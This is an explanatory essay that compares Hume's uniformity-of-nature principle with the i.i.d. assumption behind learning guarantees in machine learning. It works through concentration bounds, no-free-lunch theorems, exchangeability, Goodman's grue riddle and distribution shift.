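# Hume's uniformity of nature and the i.i.d. assumption in machine learning

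## Hume's argument and the assumption behind learning guarantees

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, where true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. Someone who expects bread to nourish them tomorrow because it has for years is reasoning inductively, and so is a programmer who builds a spam filter from last year's email to use on next year's. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739, and again in 1748, that all such inferences rely on the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that nobody can justify this assumption without arguing in a circle. This difficulty is called the problem of induction, and the assumption is called the uniformity principle, or the uniformity of nature.

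Machine learning is induction by computer, in which algorithms turn examples into rules for predicting new cases. Statistical learning theory, the field's main mathematical framework, contains theorems that bound how often such a rule will be wrong. These theorems rest on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that all data, past and future, are independent draws from one unchanging probability distribution. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) remarks in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that the i.i.d. assumption already works as a kind of uniformity-of-nature assumption, but adds that the problem of induction remains.

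### Hume's argument

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume examines how the mind moves from something it perceives to something it does not. His example is flame and heat. Nothing in the look of a flame, considered by itself, implies heat. We expect heat because the two have always gone together, which is a fact only about past flames. Hume makes the same point with bread in the fourth section of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). We know from experience that the loaves we have eaten nourished us. Hume asks what reasoning leads from this to the different proposition that another loaf of the same colour and consistence will also nourish us.

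The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument in eight numbered premises. Somewhat compressed, it runs:

1. Arguments are of two kinds. Demonstrative arguments proceed a priori (without appeal to observation) and establish what cannot conceivably be false. Probable arguments draw on experience.
2. An inference from observed cases to the next case presupposes the uniformity principle.
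3. The denial of the uniformity principle is not a contradiction, so no demonstrative argument establishes it.
4. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that very principle, and an argument may not presuppose what it sets out to prove.
5. So there is no argument for the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the premises of an inductive inference to its conclusion.
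6. An inference with no such chain of reasoning behind it is not justified.

Hume does not simply assert that induction presupposes uniformity. Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction* (2002), traces the route in the *Enquiry*. Only the relation of cause and effect takes us beyond memory and the senses, and only experience teaches us what causes what. Before any experience of billiard balls, it is as conceivable that both balls stop dead on contact as that the struck one moves off. And experience bears on a new case only if we may extend it to cases like those we have met, which is the uniformity principle. In the *Treatise* the wording is that new instances "must resemble those, of which we have had experience". (Resemble in which respects? Hume leaves that open, and the twentieth-century philosopher Nelson Goodman built a famous riddle on it.)

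Hume argues that there can be no demonstrative proof that nature is uniform, because "we can at least conceive a change in the course of nature", and what we can clearly conceive involves no contradiction. His example in the *Enquiry* is a substance that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that the same reasoning applies to the weaker claim that induction will *probably* be right, since there is no contradiction in supposing that it is not even likely to give correct conclusions. This is a modern extension of Hume's argument. Millican counts it as a major gap in the original that Hume never considers whether mathematical reasoning about probability, from a priori principles, could give induction a foundation, although Millican thinks the prospect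 highly questionable.

The only remaining support for the uniformity of nature is experience. The most common defence is that nature will go on being uniform because it has been so far, but this is itself an inference from the observed to the unobserved, so it assumes the uniformity it is meant to establish. Hume writes in the *Treatise* that "the same principle cannot be both the cause and effect of another". He anticipates the reply that bread has nourished people because it has a hidden power to nourish, and that this power explains why it will continue to. But experience showed at most that those particular loaves had the power at that time. Inferring that other loaves of the same appearance have it now takes another inductive step, and any appeal to experience to support that step needs the same justification, and so on without end.

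The last premise on the list, which moves from "no reasoning" to "no justification", is the one Hume's readers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Don Garrett and David Owen deny that Hume relies on any such premise, and read the argument as a thesis in cognitive psychology about how the mind forms expectations. Millican holds that the doubts are genuinely sceptical. There is some evidence for both readings in Hume's text. His thesis that conclusions from experience are "not founded on reasoning, or any process of the understanding" could well be psychological. But he also asks, of the supposition that nature might change, "What logic, what process of argument secures you against this supposition?", which sounds like a demand for a justification.

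### Custom

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume says that custom or habit, rather than argument, takes the mind from flame to heat. After meeting two things together often enough, we come to expect one when the other appears. His main evidence is that repetition matters. People draw from a thousand instances a conclusion that they would not draw from one, although each of the thousand is just like the one. Habits grow with repetition, but he thinks reason does not work that way, because it would conclude the same thing from considering one circle as from surveying every circle in the universe. Further evidence comes from the child who has touched a candle flame and keeps away from candles afterwards. The child is hardly likely to have found an argument for this caution if philosophers cannot find one.

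Hume did not advise anyone to stop reasoning from experience. He writes that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and that without custom all action would end at once. When he considers the objection that his own conduct refutes his doubts, he replies that he is "quite satisfied in the point" as an agent, but as a philosopher he wants to know the foundation. The *Treatise* even contains rules for judging causes and effects, one of which is that when two similar objects produce different effects, the cause must lie in some respect in which they differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* finds hardly any sign of inductive scepticism in those pages, and notes that before the twentieth century almost nobody thought Hume had raised a sceptical problem about induction.

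So people keep using induction without having proved what it presupposes. Anyone who wants to prove something about an inductive method therefore has to take some presupposition as a premise, and learning theorists do so openly.

### Learning from examples

Sterkenburg uses a textbook example in which conservationists want to count the seabass passing through a narrow strait in a coastal river. An underwater camera photographs whatever moves. For each photograph, software computes two numbers between 0 and 1, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness, so each photograph becomes a point in a square. People then label some of the photographs by hand as "seabass" or "not seabass", and these labelled photographs are the training data. Learning from examples that come with the right answers is called supervised learning.

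A prediction rule is any function that takes a photograph's size and brightness and returns a label. One simple kind is a straight line across the square, with "seabass" on one side and "not seabass" on the other. The set of rules a learning algorithm can choose from is its hypothesis class. In this example, the class contains 1,000 different lines.

A line's training error is the share of the training photographs that it mislabels. Its risk is the probability that it mislabels a new photograph. We can compute the training error but not the risk, because the new photographs do not exist yet. Inferring the risk from the training error is the kind of inference Hume questioned, from the bread already eaten to the next loaf.

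Defining this probability requires a distribution D over photographs together with their labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the standard framework puts no restriction on the shape of D, which the learner does not know. A photograph's size and brightness need not determine its label. If 60% of the photographs at some point in the square show seabass and the rest show mullet, then every rule based on those two numbers errs on at least 40% of them. The aim is therefore a risk close to the lowest available, rather than zero. A line with low risk may sort fish well without describing anything about them. In their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, a 2007 book by Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson emphasize that finding a rule with low risk differs from finding a true theory.

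The most basic way to learn is to pick the line that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theorists call this empirical risk minimization. Harman and Kulkarni call it "enumerative induction", and the name fits because the method extends what has worked on the observed cases to the rest.

### The i.i.d. assumption

Write z₁, z₂, …, zₙ for the labelled photographs. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

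D(z₁) × D(z₂) × … × D(zₙ)

and the product continues with the same D for the photographs that the camera has not yet taken. That it is a *product* is independence. That every factor contains the *same* D is identical distribution. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson put the two halves in plain words: the distribution does not depend on the outcomes of earlier trials, and it does not change through time.

Independence means that someone who already knows D can't guess one photograph any better by seeing others. It fails if a fish lingers in front of the lens and triggers a burst of near-identical pictures. Each picture may still be typical, but the second adds almost no information to the first. In the extreme case, the sample is one photograph copied 10,000 times, and any rule scores either 0% or 100% on it, whatever its risk.

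Identically distributed photographs can still vary enormously. The probability of each sort of photograph stays fixed, as does the probability of each label given the photograph. This half of the assumption fails if people label pictures from a clear spring and the camera keeps running through a muddy autumn. The autumn pictures may be independent of one another and of the spring ones, but they come from a different distribution, a change called distribution shift.

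How often real data meet the i.i.d. assumption is an empirical question. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider the assumption safe for images of digits handwritten by many different people, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists have hand-picked the few compounds with known labels. They treat drug discovery as a failure of independence, but it is at least as much a failure of identical distribution, because hand-picked compounds are not a sample from the population to which the rule will later be applied. A weaker assumption, exchangeability, requires only that the order of the data make no difference to their probability.

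### Measuring the risk of a fixed rule

First, the assumption gives us a way to measure risk. Suppose we set aside 10,000 labelled photographs as a held-out test set, choose the line without using them, and then count its mistakes on them. How far can the measured error be from the true risk?

Let f be the line and R(f) its risk. Each test photograph counts as 1 if f mislabels it and 0 if not. The measured error is the average of these n numbers. The argument about it has three steps.

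- *Each number has expected value R(f).* This step uses identical distribution. The risk is the probability of an error on a new photograph, and an old photograph has the same probability of error only because both come from D.
- *Errors in different photographs tend to cancel.* To make this exact, subtract R(f) from each number, add up the results, multiply the sum by a positive constant λ and take the exponential. The expected value of this exponential splits into a product of n separate factors, one per photograph. This step uses independence, and without it the split fails.
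- *Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8)*, because the numbers lie between 0 and 1. The rest is algebra, with λ chosen to make the bound as tight as possible.

What comes out is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For any margin t,

probability that measured error and R(f) differ by t or more ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 5% when t ≈ 0.0136, so with 95% probability the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the risk. If the line mislabels 6% of the test photographs, a reasonable estimate of its risk is between 4.6% and 7.4%. Four times as many photographs would halve the margin.

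The inequality does not depend on the shape of D or on how anyone arrived at f, so a line drawn by eye and a neural network with billions of parameters get the same margin. The independence of the photographs matters a great deal, however. Suppose the 10,000 photographs are really 100 bursts of 100, each burst showing one fish, and the line gets each burst either entirely right or entirely wrong. Then there are only 100 independent numbers to average, and the margin grows from 1.4 percentage points to 13.6.

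Sterkenburg cautions that the 95% is a probability before the sampling, and describes how often the procedure succeeds. Concluding that "this line's risk is probably near 6%" once the photographs are in requires a further step that the inequality does not supply. Sterkenburg still accepts, as most users of such guarantees do, that they provide a justification.

### Choosing a rule from a class

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a line fixed before anyone looks at the data. Empirical risk minimization uses the data to pick the line with the lowest training error. When it picks from 1,000 lines, the chosen line probably fits the data well partly by chance, so its training error will tend to be lower than its true error.

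The remedy is to control all 1,000 lines at once. For each line, the chance of a gap of t or more between training error and risk is at most 2 exp(−2nt²), so the chance that *any* of them has such a gap is at most 1,000 times that. With 10,000 training photographs, this bound is 5% at t ≈ 0.023. So with at least 95% probability, every line's training error is within 2.3 points of its risk, which Sterkenburg calls a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. The winner's risk is then at most 2.3 points above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of the line with the lowest risk. That line's training error is at most 2.3 points above its own risk, so the winner's risk exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most 4.6 points.

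PAC learning gets its name from guarantees of this form. The chosen rule is "probably, approximately" correct, where "probably" refers to the 95% and "approximately" to the 4.6 points. Leslie Valiant initiated the theory in 1984, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents it as something that anyone interested in Hume's problem ought to study.

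On average the winner does better than 4.6 points. Write |F| for the number of rules in the class F, and call the difference between the chosen rule's risk and the lowest risk in F the excess risk. Then

expected excess risk ≤ √( ln|F| / (2n) )

For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples this is about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The proof splits the excess risk in two. Let h be the line that the algorithm picks and g the line with the lowest risk. Since h makes no more training errors than g, the excess risk is at most

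[risk of h − training error of h] + [training error of g − risk of g]

The bracket for g has expected value zero. This step uses identical distribution. Because g does not depend on the sample, its error rate on the training photographs is an unbiased estimate of its error rate on new ones, but only if both come from D. The bracket for h is at most the largest gap between risk and training error anywhere in the class. Bounding this gap uses independence, as the test-set bound did, to split the expected value of an exponential into n factors. The expected largest gap is therefore at most ln|F|/λ + λ/(8n) for every positive λ, and the best choice of λ gives the square root above.

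The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand lines to a million raises it only from 1.9 points to 2.6. But a class rich enough to label 10,000 distinct photographs in every possible way has at least 2^10,000 rules. For that many rules the formula gives 0.59, which is no use as a guarantee because even tossing a coin has an excess risk of at most 0.5. For infinite classes, such as the class of all straight lines, the theory replaces the number of rules with a measure of how flexibly the class can fit data. The bound also doesn't show how good the best rule is. If the best of the 1,000 lines mislabels 30% of new photographs, the guarantee is an average risk of no more than about 32%.

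In both results, "risk" means the probability of error under D, the distribution that produced the labelled photographs. More photographs from the same strait narrow the margin around this risk. Neither inequality contains a term for any other distribution, so both concern only new cases drawn from D, as the old ones were.

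## Whether the i.i.d. assumption is Hume's uniformity principle

Learning theorists need a premise to reason from the training photographs to new ones, much as Hume's reasoner needs one to reason from the loaves already eaten to the next loaf. There is a fairly simple argument that the two premises are the same.

The learning guarantees hold for any distribution, provided that old and new data share it. Ernest Davis, reviewing a book by Valiant in SIAM News (2013), imagines someone learning what a mammal is from a random sample of labelled animals. The sample will probably contain no platypuses or echidnas, so the learner may decide that all mammals bear live young, which is right about almost every animal they will meet. If 99.9% of the mammals were instead platypuses and echidnas, the learner might decide that mammals lay eggs, and this too would be right about almost every animal from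 the same source. But anyone who learned from one source and then moved to the other would get nearly every mammal wrong.

The claim that old and new data share a distribution is about unobserved cases. Logic does not establish it, because a distribution could change tomorrow without contradiction. Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between fitting the training data and predicting well beyond them. He concludes that anyone who relies on such a link in the real world is assuming something about the physical universe.

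The data do not establish it either. Suppose we have two hypotheses about the camera in the strait. Under one, every photograph comes from D, while under the other, only the first 10,000 do and all later ones come from a different distribution. Both hypotheses give the first 10,000 photographs exactly the same probability, D(z₁) × … × D(z₁₀₀₀₀), so those photographs favour neither. Preferring the first hypothesis because distributions have rarely changed in the past would be the circular defence of induction that Hume rejected.

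So the i.i.d. assumption plays the role of Hume's principle in learning theory, and it lacks support in the same way. This doesn't show that they are the same principle, because two different premises can fill the same gap in an argument.

### Who has compared them

Philosophers who compare the i.i.d. assumption with Hume's uniformity principle generally don't claim that they are identical. In *Special Issue III* of the journal *Abstracta*, Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009) debate what the book *Reliable Reasoning* contributes to the problem of induction. Harman and Kulkarni, who wrote the book, describe learning theory as "one sort of response" to the problem, concerned with what we can show a priori. They say the simplest case assumes independent data from a single unchanging distribution, and they deny that the theory covers all inductive reasoning.

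Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, comes closer to Hume. The methods in *Reliable Reasoning* succeed only if the world contains some regularity, possibly a statistical one, for them to find. Strevens says in a footnote that assuming such a regularity means assuming "a certain kind of uniformity in nature", and that a version of the problem of induction remains even under this assumption.

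In the fifth chapter of *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), Valiant identifies two assumptions that a learner needs. The invariance assumption is that the setting in which we apply a generalization does not differ fundamentally from the one in which we learned it. The learnable regularity assumption is that there is a pattern that a learner with limited time and data can find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) recommends this chapter on the relation between Valiant's theory and the problem of induction. However, Schrier, in *Probably Approximately Correct by Leslie Valiant*, finds that Valiant does not pursue the link to Hume.

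Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, makes a similar division. One component is the uniformity of nature, which Ratti takes to mean that the world will not change drastically. This alone does not settle what to predict, because the sky could stay blue tomorrow while apples lost their seeds. So a learner also needs "canons of inductive inference", which include inductive bias and anything else that narrows down the candidate rules.

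Only Valiant's invariance assumption and Ratti's uniformity have an obvious counterpart in the i.i.d. assumption, which is that the distribution stays the same. If Valiant and Ratti are right that a learner needs more than this, induction presupposes more than the i.i.d. assumption.

### Data with nothing to learn

Suppose a fair coin toss decides the label on each photograph. The data are i.i.d. and the learning guarantees hold. Empirical risk minimization will pick a line whose risk is close to the lowest in the class, but the lowest is 50%. Poggio gives a more familiar example in *Learning as the Prototypical Inverse Problem*: nobody could learn to predict telephone numbers from people's names, however many directories they studied. Past coin tosses still support an expectation that about half of the future labels will be "seabass", but they don't help predict the label on any particular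 photograph.

In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer made a more general point with their no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorems with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty (T) or not (N) each morning. Before breakfast, a learning algorithm uses the results of earlier days to predict which it will be. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. An algorithm makes one of two predictions for each of seven possible pasts (no earlier days, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

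Here are the errors of two of them. Both predict T on the first day. After that, one predicts that each day will match the day before, and the other predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors of "same as yesterday" | Errors of "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each algorithm makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. The same is true of the other 126 algorithms. This is because, for any algorithm, each pattern of right and wrong predictions, such as right, wrong, right, belongs to exactly one history. The algorithm's first prediction is fixed, so if we know whether it was right, we know the first day's outcome. That outcome fixes the second prediction, so we can work out the second day's outcome in the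 same way, and then the third. Of the eight patterns, one has no errors, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

If all eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error of one half. A fair coin tossed every morning would produce the same distribution, so the days are i.i.d. The i.i.d. assumption therefore holds even though predicting "same as yesterday" is no better than predicting the opposite.

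Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this depends on weighting all possible situations equally. They argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gives no good reason for it. They keep a weaker result that needs no weighting. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the data are i.i.d. and the learner sees at most half as many examples as there are possible cases. For every algorithm there is a distribution D on which its expected risk is at least 25%, while another algorithm has zero risk on the same D.

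Yet the i.i.d. assumption does make a rule's past success a guide to its future success, which is a large part of what Hume thought induction presupposed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare empirical risk minimization, which picks the rule with the fewest training errors, with the opposite method, which picks the rule with the most. Under i.i.d. sampling, the first method approaches the best rule in the class and the second approaches the worst, and the same bound applies to both. Suppose that the best of 1,000 lines mislabels 6% of new photographs and the worst mislabels 94%. With 10,000 training photographs, the first method has an expected risk of at most about 8%, and the second at least 92%. But the assumption does not provide a successful rule. If the labels are coin tosses, for example, every line has a risk of 50% and the two methods do equally well.

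Inductive bias has to do that, through the choice of hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that adopting a class means assuming that some rule in it has a risk far enough below one half to be useful. The class must also exclude enough rules. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1968 that empirical risk minimization has a guarantee for every D only if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3, because they can produce all eight labellings of three photographs that do not lie in a row but can never produce all sixteen labellings of four. Rules built from sine curves of any frequency have an infinite VC dimension.

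Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, argues that the problem of induction returns at this point. Zhao proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary class defined by a formula of arithmetic has a finite VC dimension. This is probably less damaging than it sounds, because Zhao grants that we can usually tell for a particular class. The more serious worry is whether the class contains a good rule for the strait. Calculating the VC dimension can't settle that, because it depends on the fish and the cameras.

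Hume's principle therefore corresponds to the i.i.d. assumption together with an inductive bias that suits the problem, rather than to the i.i.d. assumption alone.

### Orbits and urns

In another respect the i.i.d. assumption is too strong to be Hume's principle. A planet that obeys a constant law of motion is a clear example of uniform nature, but its positions on successive nights are not independent, since tonight's position nearly fixes tomorrow's. An astronomer who treated them as i.i.d. would predict tomorrow's position from how often the planet had been in each part of the sky, and would do much worse than one who took its motion into account.

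The astronomer can do better by learning how each night's position depends on the one before, a relation that stays constant even though the position changes. Learning theorists have extended their guarantees to some data of this kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the guarantees for empirical risk minimization extend to stationary data, where the probability of a run of observations does not depend on when the run begins, but not much further. Harman and colleagues mention extensions to processes with suitable "mixing" conditions, which roughly means that an observation has less and less bearing on later ones as the time between them grows. An idealized orbit never mixes, because tonight's position fixes the position a thousand years from now.

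So nature can be uniform without the data being i.i.d., and the claim that the i.i.d. assumption is Hume's principle has to be narrowed again. An i.i.d. process is one kind of uniform process, and Hume's principle is also meant to cover others, such as the motion of planets.

Exchangeability may be a better match. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, the rest being blue. They then draw balls from the chosen urn, putting each one back. For an observer who doesn't know which urn it is, the first ball is red with probability 50%. If it is red, the second is red with probability 82%, and if that is red too, the third is red with probability 89%. The observer expects red more strongly with each red ball, much as Hume's custom grows with repetition. The draws are therefore not independent for the observer, but they are exchangeable,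 because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many red and blue balls it contains, not on their order. For example, red-red-blue and blue-red-red both have a probability of 4.5%.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this two-stage structure. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, states the theorem as follows. If R is an exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences of observations, then, under a weak technical condition,

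R = ∫ Q^∞ μ(dQ)

Here Q is the distribution of a single observation, Q^∞ is the distribution of an infinite i.i.d. sequence drawn from Q, and μ is a probability distribution over the possible Qs. In the example, μ gives each urn probability one half. An exchangeable sequence is therefore a mixture of i.i.d. sequences and behaves as if someone had drawn Q once from μ and then sampled from Q forever.

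Vovk argues that the i.i.d. and exchangeability assumptions are equivalent for infinite sequences, because any test that rejects one also rejects the other. They differ for finite sequences. If an urn holds one red and one blue ball and both are drawn without replacement, red-blue and blue-red are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, and the colours are certain to differ. In two i.i.d. draws with a probability p of red, the colours differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half, so no mixture of i.i.d. draws can make them certain to differ.

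So exchangeability is hardly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption for a learner who faces an open-ended future. It still does not cover the planet, because shuffling the nightly observations would erase the pattern of its orbit. But it adds a good model of learning from experience when the distribution is unknown.

Hume would object that de Finetti's theorem does not justify induction, because it gives no argument for exchangeability, which already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. To judge a sequence exchangeable is to judge that we could swap any observed draw with any future one without changing the probabilities. Someone who suspects that the urn will change after the hundredth draw should not accept this for draws 100 and 101, and the first hundred draws give no reason to drop the suspicion.

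### Grue emeralds

Both versions of the assumption also depend on how we describe the data. Goodman's riddle shows this with an invented colour word, "grue". In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "grue" applies to things examined before some future date t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. Expecting the next emeralds to be like the old ones could mean expecting green ones or grue ones, and these expectations conflict for emeralds first examined after t, because the grue ones would be blue.

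In terms of distributions, the riddle looks like this.

| | Share of green emeralds, before and after t | Share of grue emeralds, before and after t |
|---|---|---|
| Newly examined emeralds stay green | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 0% |
| Newly examined emeralds are blue from t on | 100%, then 0% | 100%, then 100% |

If emeralds stay green, the distribution of green is constant, but the distribution of grue shifts completely at t. Using the same evidence and theorem as we do, a learner who records whether each emerald is grue and assumes that these records are i.i.d. will predict blue emeralds after t.

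An i.i.d. sequence remains i.i.d. if we rename the observations in the same way throughout, for example by calling green "verde". Translating green into grue uses one dictionary before t and another after it, which can turn a constant distribution into a changing one. The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule the word out, because someone who had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue before t, green after) would define "green" as grue before t and bleen after, and would think that *our* word had the date in it. Writing the date into each record does not help, since no training example has a date after t, and the records are then not identically distributed in either vocabulary.

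Another reply compares the long-run results of the two policies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some date t. A person who predicts green until a blue emerald turns up will eventually settle on the truth in every case, whereas a person who always predicts that the colour is about to switch will never do so if all emeralds are green. This asymmetry is real, and it does not rely on treating "grue" as an improper word. However, it depends on which sequences we regard as possible, and for some other sets of possibilities the same analysis favours grue. It also gives no assurance about the *next* emerald, which a risk bound is meant to provide.

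Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that some philosophers conclude Hume's principle is empty, because the future will resemble the past in some respect whatever happens. The i.i.d. assumption is not empty in this way, because once we have chosen what to record, it makes a definite claim that later data can count against. Despite Goodman's riddle, we can still identify the i.i.d. assumption with Hume's principle if we do so relative to a given set of variables. The i.i.d. assumption for those variables is then a version of Hume's principle that specifies the respects in which the future resembles the past. The choice of variables also becomes a presupposition, which learning theorists make before stating their theorems.

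### One principle or many

All of this has taken for granted that induction has a single presupposition for the i.i.d. assumption to be identical to. The philosopher Elliott Sober denied this in 1988, and Samir Okasha later developed the point. On the account that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give, Sober accuses Hume of a quantifier-shift fallacy. Everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that someone is the mother of everyone. Similarly, from

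*for every inductive inference there is some assumption that it needs*

it does not follow that

*there is some assumption that every inductive inference needs.*

The baker's inference about the next loaf depends on bread that looks like this having the usual ingredients. The astronomer's inference depends on there being no large unseen body passing near the planet. Neither person has to believe the broader claim that nature is uniform, and either could be right while the other is wrong.

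If Sober is right, the i.i.d. assumption cannot be *the* uniformity principle, since there is no such thing. But it fits Sober's picture rather well, because "the data are i.i.d." is a template that yields a different assumption for each problem. The assumption that photographs from this strait are i.i.d. has no bearing on emeralds or bread, and a biologist can doubt it for reasons to do with the seabass. Claiming that all data, however described, are i.i.d. would make the assumption universal, but the claim fails for emeralds, because green and grue cannot both keep a constant distribution past t.

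Replacing one principle with many changes the sceptical problem without removing it. Sober stresses that the local assumptions also need justification. If a biologist supports the assumption about the strait with records from earlier years, that is another induction, which needs its own assumption in turn, and Hume's circle becomes a regress. Okasha finds this less troubling than resting all inductive reasoning on one enormous, untestable assumption about the world, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that it settles the matter. Okasha does seem right that there is a practical gain, because people can investigate whether a camera's images of a river in autumn still resemble those from spring, whereas nobody knows how to investigate whether nature as a whole is uniform.

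## When new data differ from the training data

In 1703 the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wrote to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz about using past cases to find the probabilities of future ones. Suppose we observe many pairs of a young and an old person, and the young person outlives the old one in 1,000 pairs and dies first in 500. Bernoulli thought we could then safely conclude that a young person is twice as likely to outlive an old one as to die first. Leibniz replied that "new diseases attack mankind", and that no number of recorded deaths limits how things may vary later. Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, quotes both letters and suggests that we can read the next three centuries of probability theory as a continuation of their debate.

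Leibniz raised his objection 36 years before Hume's *Treatise*, and it is more specific than Hume's. Hume asks what reason we have to expect the future to resemble the past, while Leibniz gives a reason to expect that, in one respect, it won't. In modern terms, he doubts that past and future deaths come from the same distribution.

Shafer has the same doubt about machine learning. He says that the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, and that researchers routinely shuffle them before applying methods that assume exchangeability. Harman and Kulkarni replied that the i.i.d. assumption has at least some useful applications, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and that the basic theory works well enough if conditions change slowly.

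### Testing for exchangeability

A well-known collection contains 9,298 handwritten digits from US zip codes. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) and *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) both test whether the order of the digits matters. The test is a betting game that takes the digits one at a time.

- *Score each digit for strangeness.* The score is the distance to the nearest digit with the same label, divided by the distance to the nearest digit with a different label. A 7 that looks more like the 1s than like the other 7s gets a high score.
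- *Rank the newest digit.* Let p be the share of digits so far that are stranger than the newest one, with ties broken at random. If the digits are exchangeable, the newest is no more likely than any other to be the strangest, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
- *Bet against this.* A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each digit by an amount that depends on p and averages 1. One of the simple bets that Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) describes in *Betting on Moments* multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p, so the gambler gains if strange digits keep turning up.

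Under exchangeability the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's capital *ever* reaches C is at most 1/C. Vovk's gambler finished with a capital of 4.71 × 10¹⁸ when the digits were in their original order and 0.0142 when the same digits were shuffled.

So the zip-code digits are not exchangeable, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf were probably too generous in calling the i.i.d. assumption safe for handwritten digits. Harman and Kulkarni's reply still holds, because they claimed only that the assumption is useful here, and a program may read digits well even if their distribution drifts. But shuffling mixes early and late digits in both the training set and the test set, so the test error measures how well the program reads the collection as a whole. To learn how a program trained on this year's letters will do on next year's, we would have to keep the digits in order and test on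 the latest ones.

The test also detects a change only after it has begun. Vovk applied it to 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company between 2007 and 2010. The capital ended at 100.50, which is decisive evidence on the scale Vovk uses, but no evidence appeared before about the 650th absence. A manager who ran the test on the first 600 would have found nothing wrong, and would have been wrong to conclude that the pattern would last.

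### Kinds of shift

Knowing that a distribution has changed does not tell us what to do about it. That depends on which part has changed. Write x for the measurements on a case and y for its label. Their joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

D(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the measurements, and p(x | y) is the probability of the measurements given the label. The three standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

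| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | possibly p(x), but not the relation we want to learn |

Covariate shift occurs if the water in the strait turns muddy but photographs of a given size and brightness are as likely as before to show seabass. Suppose a line mislabels 2% of clear photographs and 20% of murky ones. If 90% of the training photographs are clear, its risk is 3.8%. If only 30% are clear in autumn, its risk rises to 14.6%. We can calculate the autumn risk from the old labels by weighting each old photograph by p_new(x) / p_old(x), which is 7 for murky photographs and one third for clear ones. The method fails for any sort of photograph that never occurred in training, because there is nothing to reweight.

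Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University point out that covariate shift does no harm to a model that estimates p(y | x) very accurately. But most models only approximate it, and the straight line that best fits the old data may fit badly where the new data lie. Shafer thinks a stable p(y | x) is one reason some learning methods succeed on data that are not exchangeable.

A medical test gives an example of label shift. Suppose it detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 people of whom half are ill, it gives 450 true positives and 50 false ones, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. Among 1,000 people of whom 5% are ill, it gives 45 true positives and 95 false ones, so a positive result is right 32% of the time.

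The test's risk is the same in both groups, since it errs on 10% of people in each. But that risk is less impressive where only 5% are ill, because a rule that declares everyone healthy would err half as often there, even though it is medically useless.

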